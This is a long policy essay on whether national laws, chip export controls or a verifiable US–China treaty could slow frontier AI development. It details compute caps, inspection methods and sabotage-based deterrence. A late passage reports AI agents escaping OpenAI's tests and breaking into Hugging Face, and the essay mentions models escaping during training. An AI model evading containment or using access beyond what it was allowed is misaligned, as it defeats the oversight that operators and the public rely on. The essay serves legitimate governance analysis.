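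Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. By contrast, postponing a single pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, presumably because the company's other research would continue. A law that regulates the wrong part of the process could therefore do very little to slow AI development.

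### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, worked on a draft bill in June 2026 that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan cosponsored. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the act would require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with the heaviest duties for the largest developers. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

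Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Under it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026)). The casualty threshold is low enough, but the word "imminent" is a problem because nobody may be able to show that a disaster is imminent while a company is still training the model that will cause it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today.

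Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company then promised to revise part of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei takes a firmer position in his November essay, writing that states should be free in most areas to go further than federal law and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

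California, New York and Illinois have already passed transparency laws for frontier developers. A weak federal law that overrode them could leave the United States with less regulation than it has now.

Congress has passed none of these bills, and Amodei's latest proposals met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic," according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). National laws may therefore also be hard to pass, which matters if the reason for preferring them is that a treaty seems unrealistic. One legislature should still be easier to persuade than several rival governments.

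### Chip export controls

Laws on American companies don't bind Chinese ones, so the national strategy relies on limiting China's access to chips to slow it down. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Amodei credits these controls with much of the American lead in AI.

American export controls on chips have had gaps. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case against a network that they said had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries. And a president can loosen the rules, as Trump did that December when he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government got 25% of the revenue.

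Amodei supports three bills to tighten export controls. The Chip Security Act would help officials track where exported chips end up. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips, much as it has over arms sales. The Match Act aims to align allies' controls on chipmaking machines with American ones. The House has put all three into its annual defense bill, and Congress is on track to pass them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

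### How far behind China is

American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to an estimate used in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). The gap may not be stable. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models (Zimmermann, 2026, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*).

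China also has less computing power, and Anthropic calls the democracies' lead in it substantial. But China seems to be getting quite good models out of limited hardware, which may be partly due to distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic says Chinese companies are distilling American models without permission (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

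A chip shortage also protects the lead only until the shortage ends. Finke notes that the fastest-built frontier data center so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. A country that suddenly obtained enough chips could therefore have a data center to run them in within a year.

Some American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called fast and cheap. Congress could ban companies from using such models, but it could not stop a terrorist from keeping a copy.

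### What a slowdown would buy

Suppose China reaches every level of capability seven months after the United States, and both normally advance at the same speed. If the United States then slows to a fraction r of that speed and China does not slow down, the American lead shrinks by 1 − r months every month, so it lasts 7/(1 − r) months.

| American speed | Months until China draws level | Total delay at the frontier by then |
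|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 7 | 7 months |
| Half speed | 14 | 7 months |
| Three quarters | 28 | 7 months |

The last column is the same in every row because the whole delay is subtracted from the lead. A gentle slowdown still has one advantage over a complete stop, because researchers can study newer models as they go. Amodei thinks this matters a great deal. He says that trying to fix the dangers of AI using 2023 models is like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

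By Lifland's estimates, Amodei's waiting period would fit inside a seven-month lead but could use up most of it. Amodei also wrote in September that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, and the lead is too short for that. For a complete American stop to last 12 months without China catching up, China could move at no more than 7/12, or 58%, of its normal speed. For 24 months, the limit is 29%. Slowing China that much would require either much more effective export controls than today's or China's agreement.

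The real figure could be longer or shorter than seven months. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models, a slowdown in America would slow China as well. *America First*, a blog post, speculates that coordination among American companies might then work nearly as well as a global agreement, and much faster. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. The companies could also keep their lead by continuing to work in private and releasing models later, but that would do little about dangers that arise inside the companies. Theft of a model could suddenly erase the lead, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework that accompanied Amodei's June essay, names well-resourced states among the possible thieves.

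According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei responds to the worry about China by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China. This is a fair reply to anyone who opposes all regulation for fear of losing the race, but it is less convincing as a reason to do without an agreement. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, which no plausible lead could cover.

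### Keeping the lead

Many people in American politics and industry want the United States to extend its lead in AI before negotiating. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and mainly need to avoid squandering their advantage in computing power. Under the plan described by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, democracies would share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries and admit new members that met their standards. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join. Being ahead would let the leading side take more care. It should also improve that side's bargaining position, because a rival that expects to lose has more to gain from a deal.

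A seven-month lead gives the United States extra time for safety only if it slows down, and slowing down erases the lead. A lead helps in negotiations only if the leader is willing to trade some of it away, and each month of advantage may make that harder to accept at home.

The strategy may also make the race worse. In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Chinese leaders can't reliably tell a lead intended for safety from one intended for domination, and export controls give them a strong reason to build their own chip industry. Stafford and colleagues found that a state slightly behind a bitter enemy may gamble on a riskier system. Amodei's own example of a decisive advantage is a three-year lead, whereas a seven-month lead seems small enough that a rival might gamble.

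Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh armies and factories. But he agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. Even Lifland, who wants a pause as soon as possible to show China that America is serious, would resume development, as slowly as possible, if China were determined to race regardless. So they disagree mostly about whether the United States should offer restraint before or after trying to win.

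### Where national law could be enough

National law works well for harms that are serious but limited, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's network. Investigators can find the developer, courts can award damages, and another such incident would probably not end civilization. These harms don't require a treaty, although it would help if countries shared reports.

American law can protect against misuse for roughly as long as American models stay ahead of open-weight ones. If an American model could help someone make a pathogen, the law could require strong safeguards on it, but an open-weight Chinese model with the same ability might follow within a year. Governments could use that time to make DNA screening compulsory and stockpile protective equipment. China also has its own reasons to keep such a model away from terrorists, so matching national laws might be enough without a treaty,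 though a single government that didn't act would leave a gap.

Whether one country's laws could prevent a loss of control over AI depends on how long researchers take to find a way to control it. While American companies are ahead, American law covers the developers most likely to build an uncontrollable system first. If researchers found a cheap and reliable method of control before foreign developers caught up, other countries would have good reason to adopt it, and American law would have been enough. If researchers needed several years, American law would probably fail some months after a foreign developer reached the point where American companies had stopped.

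National law offers the least protection against war or coercion between states. Congress can forbid a company from building a dangerous weapon, but it can also pay the company to build one, and other countries would have no say in the decision.

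## Could an agreement to limit AI be checked and enforced?

If making superintelligence safe takes longer than the American lead lasts, Chinese developers would have to slow down too, and each government would want proof that the other's companies had done so. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published one of the most detailed plans for this, including a complete draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades.

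### The draft treaty

The draft limits training compute as follows:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed only if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve, after the developer has submitted its code and data |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute that triggers the EU's special rules. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times as much compute as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because the same amount of compute produces a better model every year. People could keep using existing models of any size, and the treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as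 self-driving cars and medical software.

Members would also have to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each cluster would have to be kept in a building that inspectors can visit, though companies would still own their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center. The draft also bans some research, mainly on making general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, on training a model across scattered sites, and on better AI chips.

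An inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body would run all this. The council above it would start with only two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the inspectorate's decisions. In an emergency the inspectorate's director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The council must also agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspicious site at short notice, so the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar weakness, and the Soviet Union cheated on it for years. The weakness matters somewhat less here, because both countries would keep spying on each other and the draft lets them act on what they find. Smaller countries would have no veto and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

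### Why large training runs are easier to find

An H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. It spends part of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one chip does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. The last column of the table shows how hard Scher and colleagues think it would be to find a data center of each size.

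| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Starting to get difficult |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Difficult |

Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 12 days on 1,000 chips and two years on 16, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and less waiting. On either set of assumptions, a forbidden run on an unregistered cluster would take a long time unless the cluster were large, and large clusters are visible. An H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. Sixteen of them therefore need only as much electricity as 16 houses, but 100,000 need as much as a small city, along with power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see.

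Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: making sure that registered chips aren't used to break the rules, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden ones. The eight proposals they compare focus mostly on the first task. They conclude that finding hidden chips would fail first if dangerous models came to need less compute. They expect satellites to find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but perhaps not smaller ones.

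Nobody has a complete list of existing AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 78% of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but only about 15% to particular buildings. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Governments could do much better than Epoch, which relied on public information and looked only for large sites. But they would have to account for almost every chip, because 1,000 chips, or one in 20,000 of the world's stock, could complete a forbidden training run in a month. Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty in very large plants.

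The draft agreement gives members 120 days to register all their clusters, though its timetable allows two years to find the smallest ones. The problem of hidden chips should be worst at the beginning. AI chips usually last only a few years, so if inspectors tracked every new chip, the hidden stock would gradually wear out.

### Checking what registered chips are doing

Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is being used for. The same chip can be used to answer customers' questions, which the draft allows, or to help train a new model. If inspectors can't tell which, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off. Inspectors can easily confirm that the chips are off, but this wastes very expensive equipment.

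*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cheaper method that mostly uses existing technology. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, while chips that answer questions mainly receive and send text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The groups could still serve customers but couldn't combine efficiently for a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables and install cameras, but they wouldn't need to see any code. However, the slow connections would also hamper permitted work with images and video. The method might also stop working if someone found a way to train models with much less communication between chips, which is one reason the draft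 bans research on such training methods.

Another option is for the operator to log every job and for inspectors to rerun a random sample to see whether they get the same results. Suppose a data center with 10,000 chips reports on 30 days of work, or 300,000 chip-days. A forbidden run would take about 29,000 chip-days, so the operator would have to falsify nearly 10% of the log. If inspectors reran 50 equal-sized pieces of work and could recognize a false one, they would miss the violation less than 1% of the time.

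A false entry is hard to recognize when a government has put great effort into making it look real. Inspectors also need a computer on which to repeat the work, and there isn't yet one that both the Americans and the Chinese would trust not to leak their code.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the main methods for checking compliance into six layers. Each layer could eventually detect large violations by itself, so anyone trying to hide one would have to evade all six.

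| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of what it has run | Some features exist, but probably can't withstand a determined government |
| Network taps | Devices examine the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research, but could be added to existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show how much work the chips did, and inspectors check that the declared work accounts for it | Needs research, but could be added to existing chips |
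| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Available now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Available now |
| National intelligence | Governments use satellites, spies and intercepted communications | Available now |

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that governments could have chip registers, inspections and cameras working within about a year. These measures have good precedent, since the IAEA already collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. Chips that report their own location would take two to four years. A tamper-proof box with its own secure processor could monitor an existing chip and disable it if anyone interfered. The box would take one or two years to develop and about another year to produce and install. Building the same protection into AI chips might take three to five years.

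That work has barely started. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the technology built into chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still finds that only a small set of the proposed mechanisms is ready to use. The two governments would also have to trust the equipment, and neither is likely to trust a device that the other designed alone. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore pays particular attention to how the two countries could develop methods that both accept.

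Until then, an agreement would depend heavily on inspectors, spies and whistleblowers. If 500 people knew about a secret project and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, somebody would almost certainly report it that year, but with 20 people the chance would be only 18%. Even the estimate for 500 people may be too optimistic, because the Soviet biological weapons program was far larger and ran for about 16 years before a senior scientist exposed it. AI researchers might speak up sooner if they thought the project could kill their own families. The draft offers whistleblowers and their relatives asylum, and governments could also offer rewards. The American financial regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

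### Protecting secrets

A developer's code and data are among its most valuable possessions. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to guard them about as closely as the location of nuclear weapons in the tense situations that might lead to a treaty. American drug companies opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention even though they had less to protect.

The usual reply is that inspectors can learn whether someone broke a rule without learning much else, as they did with the neutron detector for Soviet missiles. Similarly, a trusted computer could repeat a training job and report only whether the result matched the log. Under the draft, inspectors would read code and data at the site or through a secure system, and they couldn't take storage devices away. Military data centers would have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring, although Scher and colleagues admit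 that other members might find this unfair. Baker and colleagues would limit what inspections expose by checking only work that uses thousands of chips for months.

However, the draft also requires the inspectorate to give the American and Chinese governments everything it learns, because neither government would rely on an international body's word. But companies in each of these countries want above all to keep their methods from the other country. A ban on larger models would make some training secrets less valuable commercially, since nobody could use them to build the next product, but they would still be very useful to a country that planned to leave the treaty.

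### Better methods and forbidden research

A cap on compute gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, it would fall 27-fold in three years. Sixteen chips that would take five years to train a 10^24 FLOP model today could then train an equally capable one in 67 days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

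Inspectors could respond by lowering the cap and registering ever smaller clusters, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues call such monitoring morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they would also restrict research, though they acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce such a ban, including search warrants, sting operations, full-time auditors at AI companies, and AI systems that read a company's code and report only violations. The auditors have a precedent in the American nuclear industry, where regulators have kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978.

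Small research projects would be very hard to catch. About half of the innovations behind two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide, which is below the draft's threshold for registration. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and some of the most important improvements help only at a large scale, so researchers would still need a big computer to learn whether their ideas work at that scale.

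The ban would also deter researchers. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and most of them want a legal job. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress also slowed to a tenth of its earlier rate, the 27-fold saving would take 30 years instead of three. Progress would probably slow by less, because a small number of determined people can still have good ideas.

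These calculations assume that people do the research. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so the draft could allow everyone to keep using them. By September 2026, Amodei was warning that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Scher now expects AI to do much of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Anyone can copy an AI that does research, and the copies are harder to find than human researchers, although fewer people would object to monitoring the copies.

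This objection weakens the 2025 draft more than the others do. Inspectors would have to know whether anybody was training a new model and also what existing models were working on. Scher and colleagues warned that this problem would require more invasive controls, and they use that as one of their arguments for stopping early.

### What happens to a violator

North Korea got its bomb even though inspectors had caught it cheating, so a treaty on AI would also need penalties. Under the draft, a member accused of a violation has five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

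Treaty members would normally not supply AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty. This would give those countries a reason to join, because members could keep running existing models on supervised chips. The ban would work slowly against a country that already had a large stock of chips, and poorly against one that made its own. A stronger version would use chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. The United States and China could also install switches that let each shut down the other's data centers. That would require chips much more secure than today's, and a government might reasonably fear that its rival would use the switch in an unrelated crisis.

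A large country could also expel the inspectors. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run 100 times larger than the limit in about 29 days. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them could extend that to a decade or more, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips because they believe that good monitoring and a real willingness to act would be enough.

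To "act" here means, as a last resort, sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing data centers. The draft requires a country that does this to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the danger is over. Other members promise not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as aggression. A small country might have no choice but to keep that promise, but it is hard to believe that the United States or China would keep it after an attack on its own territory. Between those two, the more credible penalty is that if one cheats, the other resumes the AI race.

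### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments may try to stop each other's projects even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), which proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, argues that no superpower will tolerate a rival with vastly more powerful AI. The rival could lose control of its AI and endanger other countries, or keep control and use it to threaten them. Each side therefore has a reason to disable the other's most advanced projects, and if both sides know this, neither tries to get too far ahead.

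The sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks or tampering with a model to the destruction of data centers or chip factories. Governments have used sabotage before, as when the United States and Israel launched cyberattacks against Iran's nuclear program. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and stop it. Deterrence therefore requires much of the same information as a treaty, but has no inspectors to provide it.

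Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project also differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, but a saboteur has to guess how close the rival's project is to success and strike before it gets there. A saboteur who guesses wrong may start a war over a harmless project or act too late. The threat of sabotage also encourages governments to hide their projects, which makes the guesses less accurate.

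*Against racing to AGI* adds that deterrence would probably be temporary, because better chips and methods keep reducing the resources a dangerous project needs. If the two sides had not settled their differences before deterrence failed, the conflict could well escalate, possibly to nuclear war. But an unrestrained race could escalate too, and deterrence would at least give researchers more time to work on safety. It may be the best that hostile governments can manage. If they can agree on a written limit, deterrence would be safer, since each would know what the other regarded as grounds for an attack.

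### When the limits would end

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once safety researchers have a record of solving problems over many years and experts agree that the methods work. Finke examines such conditions more closely. None of the earlier treaties in his survey names a goal that would end the treaty once its members had reached it, so there is little to copy. He grades several possible conditions:

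| Condition for relaxing the limits | Follows the real danger | Easy to verify | Leaves governments free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A period without incidents is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that a much more capable model would be safe. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. Progress on safety is the most relevant condition for relaxing the limits, but the hardest to define. In one test that Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none got it to produce all ten harmful answers they wanted. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within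 five days. Governments that had relaxed the limits after the first result would have made a mistake.

Finke therefore recommends starting with a five-year agreement and using that time to set up an organization that proposes the conditions. If members can't agree on them by then, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it. Under MIRI's draft, the limits stay until the United States and China both agree to change them. So if the two countries disagree about whether AI has become safe, Finke's agreement would probably end and MIRI's would continue. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone will prefer MIRI's draft, but a government that doubts this may refuse to sign an agreement it can't let expire.

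A member could also leave the treaty early. Finke would require four months' notice, based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when construction started would be free to resume the work the treaty restricts by the time it finished. If they had to give 12 months' notice, they might have to wait another eight months. Four months is fairly short compared with other treaties, and Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

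Scher and colleagues choose a 12-month notice period because they worry more about the country that leaves. During that year it would have to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines, and afterwards the other members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. A great power that left because it thought its survival was at stake would almost certainly keep its chips, so the notice period would mainly give everyone else warning.

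### Lighter agreements

Governments could more easily accept an agreement that doesn't limit AI at all. In September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). He left chip export controls out of the proposal, and China did not immediately say whether it would accept. An alert could help the other country protect its networks, and might keep it from mistaking an accident for an attack. Such an agreement needs no inspectors, but a government could usually hide an embarrassing incident, and an alert comes only after something has gone wrong.

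Common safety standards would do more. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test whether a model would help people make weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unacceptable risk before releasing it widely.

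Such a standard may be harder to check than a ban. An inspector can see whether chips are switched off or how they are wired together. To check a safety test, the inspector has to know that the developer tested the same model it later released, that nobody tampered with the result, and that the test measures the danger properly. Scher and Thiergart think that protected areas inside existing chips could soon help with the first two, though perhaps not against a determined government. The third depends on a science of testing that is still young.

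A country would often gain less by cheating on a standard than by cheating on a ban, so its rivals might tolerate weaker checks. Weaker checks are reasonable for misuse, because governments already want to keep terrorists from getting dangerous help from AI. They are much less reassuring for loss of control, because a model could escape during training, before anyone had tested it for release.

The lighter agreements could also be steps towards a ban. MIRI's *Summary* describes a path that starts with limited information sharing and a joint promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then tell each other about major training runs in advance, and only later negotiate limits and test inspection methods together. This would give engineers time to build the missing equipment. But if training methods kept improving threefold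 a year, after a three-year delay inspectors would have to find clusters 27 times smaller.

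## Would the United States and China agree to bind themselves?

Inspectors can only check compliance with a treaty that governments have signed. The United States and China have both joined bans on biological and chemical weapons alongside governments they distrusted, so they can bind themselves when they want to.

### Why rivals agreed before

In a 2025 study for RAND, an American research institute, Boudreaux and colleagues compare the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Hatz, they argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from keeping the bomb from other countries. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until those powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" means and see a benefit in collective restraint.

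Vulnerability can't be the whole explanation, although the theory fits the dates. The United States and Russia can still destroy each other, yet they let New START expire. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, complains that superpower cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons has faltered in recent years. Rivals that couldn't destroy each other have also agreed to bind themselves, including the naval powers in 1922, and Argentina and Brazil.

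For AI, vulnerability could mean that each country fears attack by the other. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would free either side from the fear of nuclear retaliation. A disarming attack would have to find and destroy nearly all of the enemy's weapons, and nobody could test it realistically beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect its computers from outside networks. So even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

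If Fearon is right, losing the race to AGI would not mean conquest, so a government could hold back more safely but would also have less reason to seek a deal. Governments may not believe him, though. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that the mere fear of a disarming attack could lead a country to strike first.

Both countries could also be vulnerable to an AI system that neither controls. This shared danger would be a firmer basis for an agreement, because being ahead would protect neither country. But both governments would have to believe the danger is real. The Soviet bomb test of 1949 ended the American monopoly on a particular day, and everyone understood what had changed. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI's strategic value increases continuously, so there may be no single day when everyone recognizes a similar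 change.

Finally, both countries could fear what other people will do with AI. Fearon thinks the main danger from AGI is that it could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves. An agreement based on this fear would most closely resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the superpowers keep their own weapons. The United States and China could agree to keep dangerous biological abilities out of open-weight models and still compete in everything else. That would help prevent misuse but do almost nothing about loss of control.

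### How long treaties take

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | Took effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 (first US draft) | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4.5 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6.5 years |
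| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 12.5 years |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 21 months |

If talks on an AI treaty began in January 2027 and went as fast as those on New START, the treaty would take effect in October 2028. At the INF Treaty's pace, it would take effect in mid-2033. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who also contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. If he is right, even a treaty completed as fast as New START would come too late to shape that development. New START was also unusually easy, because it replaced a treaty under which the two sides had inspected each other for about 15 years.

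A slow negotiation would also make hidden clusters harder to find, because better training methods would let smaller clusters do the same work. If training efficiency triples each year, it increases more than 1,200-fold over six and a half years.

Governments can move faster when they are frightened. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it only two days later, after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. By the end of September, the Soviet Union and the United States had signed a convention that requires countries to report such accidents, and it took effect in October. Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct communications link eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

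Neither of these quick agreements limited a weapon. The 1963 test ban did, but negotiators had spent years on it before the crisis. This is a good reason to develop inspection methods and draft treaty language now, even if neither government is ready to sign.

A crisis can also halt negotiations. Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks in November 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Europe, and the talks did not resume until 1985. If a Chinese model caused a disaster in America, or the reverse, the two governments might well blame each other before they considered a treaty.

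### Statements without the two main powers

The United States and China have no binding agreement with each other on frontier AI. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, but it mainly concerns human rights and democracy, exempts national defense, and sets no limit on what companies may build. In 2023, both countries signed a nonbinding declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, but in 2025 the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which was also nonbinding.

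The AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission responded to such incidents with a joint appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
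2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call. None of the leading frontier developers is based in a country that signed, so the signatories are mostly asking for rules on other countries' companies. They still have some power, because they could set conditions on access to the European market and on sales of ASML's chipmaking machines.

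Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the appeals that week but wanted every country to immediately license AI systems and bar from its market any company that fails basic safety requirements. Unlike the appeals, these measures would require the signatories to give something up.

On September 23, two days after the Call's publication, Amodei, Altman and the head of Hugging Face, Clément Delangue, spoke to the UN Security Council. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI," according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the executives that preventing disaster could not be left to them.

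The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, had other priorities. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure." He offered allies a share in the technology's benefits instead. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, did not object to cooperation, but he warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that forced countries to take sides, and he promoted open-source models. Either country could veto a binding Security Council resolution on AI.

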